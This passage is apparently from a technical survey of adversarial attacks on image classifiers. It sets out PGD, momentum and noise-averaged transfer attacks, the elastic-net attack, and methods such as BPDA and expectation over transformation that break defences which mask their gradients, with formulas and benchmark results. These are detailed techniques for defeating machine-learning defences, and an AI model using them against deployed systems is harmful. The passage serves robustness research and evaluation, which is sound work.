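Mądry and colleagues note that isolated maxima with a much higher loss may exist where gradient methods rarely find them. Their conjecture also does not cover attacks that work without gradients, use a larger budget, or use a different norm.

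The conjecture also concerns loss, whereas robust accuracy depends only on whether the predicted label is correct. Cevher points out that cross-entropy is only an upper bound on the error, so maximising it may not produce a mistake. Suppose a model with ten labels gives the true one a probability of 0.30 and each of the others about 0.08. It classifies the image correctly with a loss of 1.20. If it instead gives the true label 0.45 and one wrong label 0.50, it misclassifies the image even though the loss is only 0.80. An attack can therefore cause more misclassifications than PGD without reaching a higher loss.

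### Results on PGD-trained models

Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network on 40-step PGD examples with ε = 0.3 on a 0–1 pixel scale. The table shows the network's accuracy under white-box attacks that require increasing amounts of computation.

| Attack | Gradient evaluations per image | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98.8 |
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6 |
| PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8 |
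| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 800 | 90.4 |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 2,000 | 89.3 |

The same architecture trained on unmodified digits was 99.2% accurate without an attack and 6.4% accurate under FGSM, so adversarial training made a very large difference. Restarts lowered the accuracy by a further 2.5 to 2.8 points, even though the losses in the restart experiments were very similar. This is possible because an attack needs only one successful run, and a small difference in loss can decide whether a run succeeds on an image near the boundary between two labels.

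Mądry and colleagues also tried PGD with the Carlini–Wagner (CW) loss, which compares the model's score for the true label with its highest score for a wrong one. The model kept 94.0% accuracy after 40 steps, slightly more than against PGD with cross-entropy. This result fits the conjecture, but it covers only one alternative loss.

For CIFAR-10, they used ε = 8 on a 0–255 pixel scale and compared three ways of training the same wide network. Each row below is a separate model.

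| Trained on | No attack (%) | FGSM (%) | PGD, 7 steps (%) | PGD, 20 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified images | 95.2 | 32.7 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| FGSM examples | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PGD examples (7 steps) | 87.3 | 56.1 | 50.0 | 45.8 |

Testing a model only with a one-step attack is unsafe. The FGSM-trained model was more accurate under FGSM than on unmodified images, yet PGD fooled it every time. Mądry and colleagues explain that FGSM produces a very restricted set of examples, which the network can learn to recognise. Training on PGD examples also improved robustness to FGSM. The PGD-trained model's accuracy was 46.8% under PGD with the CW loss, close to the 45.8% under ordinary PGD.

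Tramèr and colleagues had recommended taking a random step before FGSM. This strengthened the attack only against the model trained on unmodified images, lowering its accuracy from 32.7% to 25.1%, but it raised the PGD-trained model's accuracy from 56.1% to 60.3%. PGD training probably makes the loss around an image smoother, so the gradient at the image is already a good guide and the random step wastes part of the perturbation budget.

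Robustness also required a larger network. Small MNIST networks that had good accuracy after ordinary training predicted the same digit for every image when trained on PGD examples. On CIFAR-10, a narrower network had 43.7% accuracy under 20-step PGD and 79.4% without an attack, compared with 45.8% and 87.3% for the wide network.

Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory". Later models have improved on it considerably. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, includes a 2024 model with 93.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without an attack and 68.9% under AutoAttack.

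### PGD's lead shrinks in transfer

Mądry and colleagues also attacked the two PGD-trained models with examples made on other networks. The table compares FGSM with a single PGD run of 40 steps on MNIST and 7 on CIFAR-10. A positive lead means PGD reduced the target's accuracy more than FGSM did.

| Target | Source model | FGSM (%) | PGD (%) | PGD's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | The target itself | 95.6 | 93.2 | 2.4 |
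| MNIST | Separately trained copy | 96.8 | 96.0 | 0.8 |
| MNIST | Different architecture | 95.4 | 96.4 | −1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | The target itself | 56.1 | 50.0 | 6.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Separately trained copy | 67.0 | 64.2 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Copy trained on unmodified images | 85.6 | 86.0 | −0.4 |

On both datasets, PGD's lead fell by more than half when the source was a separately trained copy, and disappeared when the source differed more from the target. On CIFAR-10 the order reversed, but by too little to mean much. Neither attack there lowered the model's accuracy far below the 87.3% it had with no attack.

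PGD was still stronger than FGSM when neither network had adversarial training and both had the same architecture. FGSM examples transferred between two MNIST networks left 41.9% accuracy, and PGD examples left 26.0%. For two wide CIFAR-10 networks, the figures were 21.3% and 0.0%. The 0.0% is odd because white-box PGD with the same number of steps left such a network at 4.1%, and a transfer attack should normally be weaker. Mądry and colleagues chose matching architectures because they expected examples to transfer most easily between them, so these results may not hold for less similar networks.

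The choice of source model can matter more than the number of steps. In *MNIST challenge*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) invited researchers to attack a PGD-trained network whose weights they kept secret until October 2017. Examples made on a single adversarially trained public network left the secret network with 97.7% accuracy under FGSM and 97.8% under PGD. Florian Tramèr ran PGD against three separately trained copies at once and reduced accuracy to 93.5%. After the weights were released, 100-step white-box PGD reduced it to 92.5%, one point lower.

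### Attacks that changed the norm

Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-Based Adversarial Examples*, attacked the MNIST model without the limit of 0.3 per pixel. Their method, the elastic-net attack (EAD), has no fixed budget and instead penalises the size of the change:

minimise c · f(x′) + β‖x′ − x‖₁ + ‖x′ − x‖₂², with every pixel between 0 and 1

The term f falls as the wrong label's score rises above the others, and stops falling once that score leads by a chosen margin. The constants c and β set the weight of each term. Sharma and Chen used 1,000 test digits to make adversarial examples against three undefended networks jointly, then transferred them to the PGD-trained model.

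In targeted attacks, EAD succeeded 98.5% of the time at its best margin, while PGD reached 68.5% and I-FGSM 75.1% at their best budgets. In untargeted attacks, EAD and PGD succeeded about equally often (99.6% and 99.9%), but PGD needed a budget of 0.8 per pixel, and its average ℓ1 change was 270.5, compared with 57.7 for EAD.

Sharma and Chen conclude that ℓ∞ distance alone is a poor measure of how visible a change is. This is a fair objection to the choice of budget, but it is not evidence against the conjecture. The largest pixel change in EAD's examples averaged 0.999 at that margin, so a typical example changed at least one pixel almost from black to white or the reverse. The model had not been trained against such changes. As Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey. When Sharma and Chen retrained the model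 with ε = 0.4, its accuracy without an attack fell to 11.35%, the share of 1s in the test set.

Mądry and colleagues' own ℓ2 test of the same MNIST model is more troubling. PGD failed to find adversarial examples even at ε = 4.5 (pixels 0–1), a budget large enough to change what digit a person would see. An early version of their paper presented this as resistance to ℓ2 attacks. The final version retracts that interpretation because an attack that uses only the model's decisions, not its gradients, showed the model to be much less robust.

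The likely cause is the network's first layer. Only three of its 32 filters were active, and each one set pixels below a threshold to zero. Changes below the threshold do not affect the output, so the gradient there is zero and gives PGD no direction to move in. The attack that succeeded does not use gradients, so it does not contradict the conjecture as worded. But people use PGD to judge whether a model is robust, and here it overestimated robustness. More restarts would not necessarily have revealed the problem.

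### Attacks within the original limit

White-box attacks that keep the ℓ∞ norm and the original ε are the best test of the conjecture. Madry, Makelov and colleagues released the secret MNIST network and then ranked such attacks on a public leaderboard until May 2022. The table lists some of them.

| Attack | Submitted | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 100 steps | November 2017 | 92.52 |
| PGD, 100 steps, 50 restarts | November 2017 | 89.62 |
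| First-order attack on score differences, best target label | May 2018 | 88.85 |
| Distributionally Adversarial Attack | August 2018 | 88.79 |
| Square Attack (no gradients) | January 2020 | 88.25 |
| PGD with Output Diversified Initialization | February 2020 | 88.13 |
| Guided Local Attack | August 2021 | 88.00 |

Restarts lowered accuracy by 2.9 points, and new attacks over almost four years lowered it by another 1.6 points, or 162 of the 10,000 test images. Square Attack and PGD with a new starting rule, two very different attacks, ended within 0.2 points of each other, which suggests that few adversarial examples for this model remain undiscovered.

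The CIFAR-10 results look similar, though the record is shorter. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) released a network in *CIFAR10 challenge* with ε = 8 (pixels 0–255). PGD with 20 steps reduced its accuracy to 47.04%, and adding ten restarts reduced it to 45.21%. The Distributionally Adversarial Attack reached 44.71% in August 2018. The conjecture was roughly right for these two models, provided that PGD had many restarts.

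Both models had trained on PGD examples, however, and the conjecture holds less well for other defences. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020) developed the Output Diversified Initialization in the table. It first moves the image so that the model's output scores shift in a random direction, then runs the usual attack from there instead of from a random point in the ball. This is still a first-order attack with the same norm and budget. Added to existing attacks, it lowered the accuracy of recently proposed defences by between 1% and 17%. Random starts in the ball can therefore miss many adversarial examples that a first-order attack could find, so a model that resists PGD with restarts may still be vulnerable to a stronger first-order attack.

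## Variance-reduced I-FGSM, 2018

The high losses that PGD finds on a source model help a transfer attack only if the target model's loss is also high. Two groups therefore tried to improve I-FGSM's transfer by using an average of gradients instead of the gradient at the current image. MI-FGSM, introduced by Dong and colleagues in 2017, averages over the earlier steps of the attack. vr-IGSM, introduced by Wu, Zhu and colleagues in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018), averages over noisy copies of the current image.

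### Momentum, the rival method

MI-FGSM keeps a running sum g of past gradients and steps along its sign:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)‖₁, with g₀ = 0

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The decay factor μ controls how much weight earlier gradients keep. With μ = 0 the attack is I-FGSM, and with μ = 1 every past gradient counts equally. Dividing each gradient by its ℓ1 norm stops one large gradient from outweighing the rest. Suppose one pixel's normalised derivatives over three steps are in the ratio 5, 4 and −2. I-FGSM moves the pixel up twice and then down. MI-FGSM with μ = 1 has running sums of 5, 9 and 7, so it moves the pixel up three times. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) identifies the rule as heavy-ball momentum, a long-established way to speed up gradient descent. Each step still needs only one gradient evaluation.

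Dong and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with ε = 16 (pixels 0–255) and ten steps. With Inception v3 as the source, MI-FGSM fooled Inception v4 48.8% of the time and ResNet-152 35.6% of the time, compared with 22.8% and 16.2% for I-FGSM. MI-FGSM still fooled the source model every time. Its success rate against two adversarially trained versions of Inception v3 was roughly double that of I-FGSM, but still only about 15%. Decay factors around 1 worked best among those they tried between 0 and 2. The method won the targeted and untargeted attack contests at NIPS 2017.

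They found that successive perturbations pointed in more similar directions under MI-FGSM than under I-FGSM, and argued that this steadier movement helps an attack escape local maxima specific to the source model. They also suggested a simpler explanation, that steadier steps make the total change larger in ℓ2 norm, which may itself help transfer.

### Shattered gradients and the smoothed loss

Wu and colleagues built on *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017), which reports that the gradients of standard feedforward networks increasingly resemble white noise as the networks get deeper. They hypothesised that this noise makes adversarial examples transfer less well between networks. Two accurate classifiers must broadly agree on which images belong to which class, so their losses should have similar large-scale slopes. But the losses may differ in their small local fluctuations, which also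 affect the gradient at any single point.

The same 2017 work found that gradients shatter far less in residual networks, in which shortcuts carry signals past some layers. Many of the source models in the 2018 experiments were ResNets or DenseNets, which have such shortcuts, so "shattered" may be too strong a word for their gradients. The attack requires only that the gradient vary between nearby inputs in ways that other models do not share.

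To remove the ripples, Wu and colleagues maximise a smoothed loss within the same norm ball:

J_σ(x) = E[ J(x + ξ, y) ], where ξ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each pixel value

The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attack can estimate the gradient of J_σ from m noisy copies of the current image. One step of vr-IGSM is

Gₜ = (1/m) · [ ∇ₓJ(xₜ + ξ₁, y) + … + ∇ₓJ(xₜ + ξₘ, y) ]

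xₜ₊₁ = P( xₜ + α · sign(Gₜ) )

where P is the projection onto the permitted box. Each step draws new noise and costs m gradient evaluations. The noise serves only to compute the gradient and does not remain in the adversarial example. A single step of length ε gives the one-step version, vr-FGSM.

The usual settings were m = 20 and σ = 15 on the 0–255 scale. Noise of this size moves an image about as far in ℓ2 distance as changing every pixel value by 15, the full perturbation budget in most of the ImageNet experiments. The attack therefore averages gradients over a region about as wide as the norm ball.

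Wu and colleagues applied an existing idea, averaging over noise, to transfer attacks. SmoothGrad, a 2017 method for showing which pixels influence a prediction, averages over noise to make its pictures clearer, and other researchers were using similar averages in white-box attacks on defences.

### An example in one dimension

The loss J(x) = x + 0.1 sin(20x), for example, is a steady upward slope with a ripple on it. Its gradient is 1 + 2cos(20x). At x = π/20, or about 0.157, the gradient is −1, so a sign step moves left even though the loss rises to the right overall.

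Gaussian averaging multiplies a wave sin(bx) by exp(−b²σ²/2), so it shrinks high-frequency waves much more than low-frequency ones. For b = 20 and σ = 0.1, the factor is exp(−2), about 0.135. The smoothed gradient is 1 + 0.27cos(20x), which is positive everywhere. At x = π/20 it is 0.73, so the sign step moves right.

An attack can only estimate this value. At x = π/20, the gradient at one noisy copy has a standard deviation of about 1.39, so the mean of 20 copies has a standard error of about 0.31. The estimate from 20 copies has the wrong sign roughly 1% of the time, compared with about 41% for a single copy.

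The noise level σ determines how smooth the loss becomes, and the number of copies m determines how accurately the attack estimates the smoothed gradient. More copies cannot make up for too little smoothing. At σ = 0.02, the smoothed gradient at x = π/20 is still −0.85, so extra copies only make the attack more likely to step in the wrong direction. In this example, the smoothed gradient is positive everywhere only if σ is above about 0.059.

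Heavy smoothing does no harm in this example because the underlying trend is a straight line. In a network, the useful large-scale trend also bends, and averaging over too wide a region flattens it. A broad wave with b = 2 keeps 98% of its slope at σ = 0.1 but only 14% at σ = 1.

The name "variance-reduced" is slightly misleading, because vr-IGSM reduces the variation of the gradient between neighbouring points, not sampling error. I-FGSM's gradient has no sampling error, since an ordinary trained network gives the same gradient each time at the same point. vr-IGSM introduces sampling error by adding noise, then averages most of it away.

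On the same example, MI-FGSM also moves left at first, because its first step uses only the gradient at the starting point. With μ = 1 and steps of 0.02, the attack then swings back and forth between about 0.057 and 0.157, around a local maximum near 0.105, and never gets to the right of its starting point. Momentum averages gradients from points the attack has already visited, while the noisy copies also sample points it has not reached.

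### Comparing the gradients of source and target

Wu and colleagues tested their hypothesis by measuring the cosine similarity between the gradients of a source model and a target model on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. They used one pair with similar architectures, VGG-13 and VGG-16, and one with different architectures, DenseNet-121 and VGG-13. For both pairs, averaging the source model's gradient made it more similar to the target's, and the similarity kept rising as m increased. The similarities were small, on a plot whose axis ends at about 0.2, but two random directions in a space of this size would typically have a similarity below 0.01.

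This supports the hypothesis, but it compares gradients around the original image. The attack takes several steps away from that image and uses only the signs of the gradients.

Another test split ResNet-34's gradient into a part along the averaged gradient, estimated from 1,000 noisy copies of the input, and a remainder at right angles to it. A small change in either direction made ResNet-34 mislabel the image. A small change along the averaged gradient also changed DenseNet-121's label, but even a large change along the remainder did not. The original plot shows results for only one photograph, of a table lamp. Wu and Zhu report consistent results for other models in a revised version of the work, *Towards Understanding and Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2020).

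### Results on ImageNet

For the main experiments, Wu and colleagues chose 5,000 photographs that every model in the experiment classified correctly. The perturbation limit was ε = 15 on the 0–255 pixel scale. I-FGSM took 100 steps of size 1, and vr-IGSM took 5 steps of size 5 with 20 noisy copies per step, so each used 100 gradient evaluations per image. The table also includes the one-step attacks.

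| Success rate (%) | FGSM | vr-FGSM | I-FGSM | vr-IGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient evaluations | 1 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| DenseNet-121 to ResNet-152 | 34.4 | 66.7 | 50.1 | 80.6 |
| ResNet-152 to DenseNet-121 | 39.2 | 67.2 | 52.5 | 81.3 |
| ResNet-34 to VGG-19 | 46.7 | 68.8 | 49.1 | 74.5 |
| VGG-13 to DenseNet-121 | 23.0 | 48.4 | 24.1 | 49.2 |
| VGG-19 to ResNet-152 | 18.7 | 46.4 | 16.7 | 41.6 |
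| VGG-13 to VGG-19 | 54.2 | 84.6 | 90.6 | 96.4 |

vr-IGSM beat I-FGSM on all 20 pairs tested, by about 24 points on average. The gain was only 4 to 6 points between the two VGG networks, where I-FGSM already succeeded more than 90% of the time. For the other 18 pairs it was between 19 and 33 points.

The one-step results show that averaging gradients can help without changing the number or length of steps. FGSM and vr-FGSM both take one step of size ε and differ only in its direction. FGSM cannot benefit from more gradient evaluations, because repeating the calculation at the same point gives the same result. With 20 evaluations, vr-FGSM also beat 100-step I-FGSM for 18 of the 20 source-target pairs. When the source was a VGG network and the target was not, the extra steps of vr-IGSM brought almost no further gain and sometimes lowered the success rate.

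### Is the step schedule responsible?

The comparison with I-FGSM uses the same number of gradient evaluations for both attacks but different numbers of steps. Long runs of I-FGSM tend to overfit the source model, so 100 small steps may be a poor choice for a transfer attack. The step schedule can also matter a lot. *Adapting Step-size* (2023) nearly doubled I-FGSM's transfer success by changing only how the attack sets its step length.

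Another experiment by Wu and colleagues allows a rough check because it ran I-FGSM with vr-IGSM's schedule of 5 steps of 5. The two experiments have two pairs in common:

| Success rate (%) | I-FGSM, 5 steps | I-FGSM, 100 steps | vr-IGSM, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 to VGG-13 | 58.7 | 62.2 | 82.2 |
| VGG-13 to DenseNet-121 | 15.9 | 24.1 | 49.2 |

I-FGSM did no better with the short schedule, so the schedule probably does not explain vr-IGSM's lead. This check is rough because the experiments used different photographs. FGSM's success rates for the same two pairs differed by 4 to 5 points between experiments, but the gaps in the table are more than 20 points.

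### How much did averaging add to momentum?

Wu and colleagues also ran MI-FGSM, vr-IGSM and a combination of the two, all with five steps of size 5. They do not state the budget for this experiment, but it was probably 15 again. The I-FGSM figures below come from their separate five-step experiment, so differences of a few points from that column mean little.

| Success rate (%) | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | vr-IGSM | Combination |
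|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient evaluations | 5 | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-18 to DenseNet-121 | 49.2 | 65.6 | 73.1 | 86.5 |
| ResNet-18 to VGG-13 | 58.0 | 70.4 | 77.7 | 86.7 |
| DenseNet-121 to ResNet-18 | 63.8 | 72.7 | 84.5 | 91.1 |
| DenseNet-121 to VGG-13 | 58.7 | 68.7 | 80.3 | 86.7 |
| VGG-13 to ResNet-18 | 26.8 | 43.1 | 58.6 | 74.3 |
| VGG-13 to DenseNet-121 | 15.9 | 28.4 | 44.7 | 60.9 |

Averaging over noise beat momentum for every pair, by 7 to 16 points, but it used 20 times as many gradient evaluations. Momentum achieved roughly half of vr-IGSM's gain over I-FGSM without the extra evaluations. An attacker with little computing power would do better to start with momentum.

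It is less clear how well momentum would do with 100 evaluations. Taking more steps is unlikely to close the gap, because in *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability*, MI-FGSM transferred less well to Inception v3 after 300 steps than after ten. That test used a different source model and settings, and Wu and colleagues did not try other ways of using the extra evaluations.

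The combination had a success rate 6 to 16 percentage points higher than vr-IGSM alone, with no additional gradient evaluations. Averaging over past steps and averaging over nearby points therefore seem to correct partly different errors. Later transfer attacks also average over nearby points. One of these, the Gradient Relevance Attack, included in the review by Wang and colleagues, adds a penalty when the signs of the gradient fluctuate between successive steps.

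### When iterated attacks transfer better than FGSM

In the five-step experiment by Wu and colleagues, I-FGSM transferred better than FGSM for 22 of 30 pairs of models. The eight exceptions all had a VGG network as the source and a ResNet or DenseNet as the target. Kurakin and colleagues had concluded that one-step attacks transfer better than iterated ones.

Wu and colleagues suggest that the better method depends on how similar the two models are. Similarity cannot be the whole explanation, because it is the same in both directions, while the better method can change with direction. When examples were made on ResNet-101 and tested on VGG-13, I-FGSM succeeded more often than FGSM (41.6% to 38.9%), but in the other direction FGSM did better (14.8% to 10.8%). Wu and colleagues make the same point about theories that attribute transfer to similar decision boundaries, since I-FGSM examples made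 on DenseNet-121 fooled VGG-13 58.7% of the time, but those made on VGG-13 fooled DenseNet-121 only 15.9%.

The schedule may account for part of the disagreement with earlier work. Dong and colleagues used ten steps of 1.6 at ε = 16, so a pixel needed all ten to reach the edge of its range. With five steps of 5 at ε = 15, a pixel can reach the edge in three. *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (2022) also found that I-FGSM transfers better than FGSM if it takes enough steps. It links the improvement from larger and more numerous steps partly to a larger ℓ2 change, but notes that if this were the only factor, I-FGSM could never beat FGSM.

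The choice of source model also mattered. On ImageNet, the best sources were accurate networks with relatively few parameters. On MNIST, FGSM examples with ε = 40 (pixels 0–255) fooled other networks 63–64% of the time when the source had no hidden layers, but only 29–31% of the time when it had eight. This would be consistent with gradients becoming noisier with depth. But there were exceptions on CIFAR-10, and Wu and colleagues write that they do not fully understand the pattern.

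### CIFAR-10 and the LeNet exception

On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues ran I-FGSM and vr-IGSM with the same schedule, five steps of size 4 with ε = 10 on a 0–255 pixel scale, so the schedule cannot explain any difference in results. However, vr-IGSM again used 20 times as many gradient evaluations. The models were a ResNet-20 with 92.4% accuracy, a DenseNet with 94.2%, and LeNet, a much older and smaller model, with 76.9%.

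| Source | Target | I-FGSM (%) | vr-IGSM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | DenseNet | 85.9 | 97.6 |
| DenseNet | ResNet-20 | 92.9 | 99.0 |
| LeNet | ResNet-20 | 30.8 | 31.7 |
| LeNet | DenseNet | 30.6 | 31.3 |
| ResNet-20 | LeNet | 24.9 | 26.9 |
| DenseNet | LeNet | 25.9 | 28.4 |

The attack gained almost nothing with LeNet as the source model. With one step and 100 noisy copies, the success rate of LeNet's examples against ResNet-20 fell from 29.0% to 28.7%. Wu and colleagues attribute this to LeNet's low accuracy, which suggests that its decision boundaries differ from those of the better networks. Averaging gradients over noisy copies removes small local fluctuations, but it cannot align the gradients of two models that differ at a larger scale.

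LeNet is also shallow, so its gradients may have had little noise to remove, which would fit the shattered-gradient hypothesis equally well. This would not explain the small gains when LeNet was the target and the gradients came from a deeper network, so differences between the models probably contribute.

### Ensembles and targeted attacks

An attacker can also make one example against several source models at once. Wu and colleagues did this by averaging the models' outputs and computing the gradient of the resulting loss, and noise averaging still helped. Their untargeted test used ε = 15 on a 0–255 pixel scale, the stricter top-5 measure of success, and 200 gradient evaluations per source model both with and without noise averaging. With three ResNets as sources, noise averaging raised success against DenseNet-121 from 43.0% to 75.5%. With VGG-11 and DenseNet-161 as sources, it raised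 success against ResNet-152 from 18.5% to 56.4%.

Targeted transfer is much harder than untargeted transfer. With ε = 20 (pixels 0–255), adversarial examples made on ResNet-101 and DenseNet-121 caused ResNet-152 to output the chosen label 11.6% of the time without noise averaging and 37.1% with it. Against VGG-16, the rate rose from 2.6% to 14.1%. Using five source models raised the VGG-16 rates to 42.1% without averaging and 72.1% with it.

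These targeted comparisons are less fair. Both attacks took 20 steps, but vr-IGSM used 400 gradient evaluations per source model and I-FGSM used 20. Wu and colleagues had found that more steps improve a targeted I-FGSM attack when the step size is as large as 15, as it was here, so running I-FGSM for longer might have closed some of the gap.

### Choosing σ and m

Wu and colleagues found that a moderate noise level worked best, as the one-dimensional example would suggest. The best level was about 15 on the 0–255 scale when ResNet-18 was the source model and about 20 when DenseNet-161 was. They explain that too little noise leaves the loss rough, while too much biases the gradient. *Sampling-based Fast Gradient Rescaling Method for Highly Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2022) kept σ = 15 in its tests of vr-FGSM.

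In Wu and Zhu's tests, adding more noisy copies always helped, but the benefit began to level off at about 30. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of copies, m, so halving it takes four times as many gradient evaluations. The usual choice of 20 copies allows more steps within a fixed number of gradient evaluations.

Because the attack maximises the average loss over noisy images, its examples should also survive changes to the image. Wu and colleagues tested this with DenseNet-121 as the source and ResNet-34 as the target. Rotation, added noise, blurring and JPEG compression each destroyed fewer of the variance-reduced examples than of the ordinary ones, although the attack averages only over noise.

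### The later version and an independent test

The 2020 version by Wu and Zhu renames the method the "smoothed gradient attack", or sg-IGSM, which describes it better. The main ImageNet results are unchanged, but the new version corrects I-FGSM's success rate for transfer from VGG-13 to DenseNet-121 to 15.9%. The 2018 text had mistakenly given FGSM's figure, 19.1%. The new version also drops the claim that iterated attacks usually transfer better than FGSM, but keeps the table behind it.

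Shi, Wang and Han (2019), in *Curls & Whey*, tested vr-IGSM independently and found much smaller gains. They searched for the smallest ℓ2 change that fooled the target instead of fixing an ℓ∞ budget. The search used feedback from the target, so it was not a pure transfer attack. They also stepped along the gradient itself instead of its sign.

vr-IGSM needed a smaller median change than I-FGSM for 21 of 24 pairs of different models on ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet, a version with smaller images. Most of the improvements were modest. From ResNet-101 to DenseNet-161, for example, the median fell from 2.06 to 1.91. The average change was larger under vr-IGSM for 14 of the 24 pairs, which suggests that it did considerably worse on some images.

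MI-FGSM needed a larger median change than vr-IGSM for all 24 pairs, and than I-FGSM for most. This is consistent with its success at a fixed ℓ∞ budget. If momentum helps partly by making the ℓ2 change larger, as Dong and colleagues suggested, it will also worsen MI-FGSM's results on a test that rewards small ℓ2 changes.

With ResNet-18 as the source, vr-IGSM was worse than I-FGSM against two adversarially trained targets. The median change rose from 2.88 to 3.28 for Inception v3 and from 3.32 to 3.38 for Inception-ResNet v2. vr-IGSM was also worse in seven of eight white-box tests, where the attacker already has the target's exact gradient and smoothing only makes it less accurate.

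However, Shi and colleagues may have underestimated the method because they set its noise level to 1. That was the lowest value in a sensitivity test of their own noise-based attack, which worked best at about 10 for the pair they examined. With so little noise, vr-IGSM may have left most of the ripples in place.

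## Where fixed-step PGD fails and how it was repaired, 2018–2026

When PGD fails to fool a model, the model may be robust, or its gradients may be useless to the attack. Researchers call the second case gradient masking. The threshold filters in Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network were an accidental example. From 2018 onwards, researchers found masking in many published defences, as well as two faults in PGD itself that made models look more robust than they were.

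### Defences that hide their gradients

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) tested nine defences from ICLR 2018 whose creators claimed, without mathematical proof, that they resisted white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking caused by the defence's design. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and the seventh partly, while staying within the budgets the creators had set.

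A defence can make gradients useless in several ways. It may contain an operation with no useful derivative, such as rounding. It may make random choices, so that each gradient describes only one of many possible versions of the model. Or it may run a long loop of computations that makes gradients shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control. Athalye and colleagues call gradients of the first kind "shattered", a word that Wu and colleagues' work on transfer uses instead for noise in the gradients of deep networks.

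Thermometer encoding is an example of the first kind. It turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so 0.66 becomes six ones and four zeros. A small change to the pixel usually doesn't change the row, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. Its inventors tested it without adversarial training, using a version of PGD adapted to the encoding, and measured 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 (pixels 0–1).

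Athalye and colleagues attacked this defence with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which uses the real encoding in the forward pass and replaces it with a smooth ramp of roughly the same shape in the backward pass. The resulting gradient points in a useful direction but is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps. Accuracy fell to 1% at ε = 0.015 and to 0% at ε = 0.031. A second version of the defence added adversarial training, and its accuracy fell from 80% to 30%, which is lower than PGD training achieves without the encoding.

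Some defences clean up an image before classifying it. Because the cleaned image looks much like the original, an attacker can ignore the cleaning step in the backward pass. With this approximation, Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of one such defence, PixelDefend, from the reported 46% to 9%. They broke six defences completely and one, Defense-GAN, only partly, leaving it with 55% accuracy on MNIST. One of the six had been proposed as a detector of adversarial examples rather than as a defence.

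The two defences that did not mask their gradients both used adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model kept 47% accuracy at ε = 0.031, and the other kept 15% at ε = 0.015. Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the original claims about either defence.

They also listed five warning signs of masking:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterated one.
- An attack without access to the model's gradients succeeds more often than a white-box attack.
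- An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images.
- Random sampling in the norm ball finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

The second sign appeared in the original results for thermometer encoding. Examples transferred from another model reduced accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack reduced it only to 80%.

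Athalye and colleagues warned that their list of signs of gradient obfuscation may not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) write in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that other researchers nevertheless began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. They argue that the list cannot serve as a conclusive test, particularly for defences that inject random noise into the network.

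### Averaging over a defence's own randomness

One of the nine defences resizes each image to a random size and pads it at random before classifying it. A change that fools the model at one size may fail at the next, so PGD with a single gradient per step follows a guide that keeps changing. Expectation over transformation (EOT) attacks the average loss instead:

∇ₓ E[ J(t(x), y) ] = E[ ∇ₓ J(t(x), y) ]

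Here t is a random transformation drawn from the defence's distribution. At each step the attacker computes several gradients at the current image, each with a newly drawn t, and takes an ordinary PGD step along their mean.

*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, which introduced the resizing defence, dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible" and reported 32.8% accuracy under its strongest attack. Expectation over transformation (EOT) reduced this to 0.0% at ε = 0.031, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it worked ten times out of ten. *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* proposed randomly switching off parts of the network and tested this defence with a single gradient step. Averaging ten gradients at each step reduced accuracy to 0% at the same ε.

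The EOT formula has the same form as the one for vr-IGSM, but EOT averages gradients over the target's own randomness. This estimates the gradient of the target's average loss, which the attacker wants to raise, and more samples make the estimate more accurate. With vr-IGSM, the attacker adds noise to copies of the input and averages their gradients to get a result that deliberately differs from the source model's own gradient.

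### Randomised ensembles

Averaging can still mislead when a defence switches between quite different models. A randomised ensemble picks one of its member models at random for each prediction. Earlier work had found, using PGD on the expected loss, that a two-member ensemble was about 15 points more robust than a single adversarially trained model. Sampling error did not affect this result, because an attacker can compute the expected loss exactly when there are only two members.

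Dbouk and Shanbhag showed that the test was unsound. For linear classifiers, the gradient of the expected loss is a weighted sum of the ensemble members' gradients, so PGD attacks an auxiliary classifier that may not resemble any member.

Suppose an ensemble picks one of two classifiers with equal probability, and an attacker may move a point by a distance of up to 1. The first misclassifies the point once it has moved 0.8 to the right, and the second once it has moved 0.8 up. Moving the full distance in either direction fools one classifier, so the ensemble is wrong half the time. If the two classifiers' gradients are equally large, their average points diagonally, so PGD from the original point ends about 0.71 to the right and 0.71 up, where it fools neither classifier.

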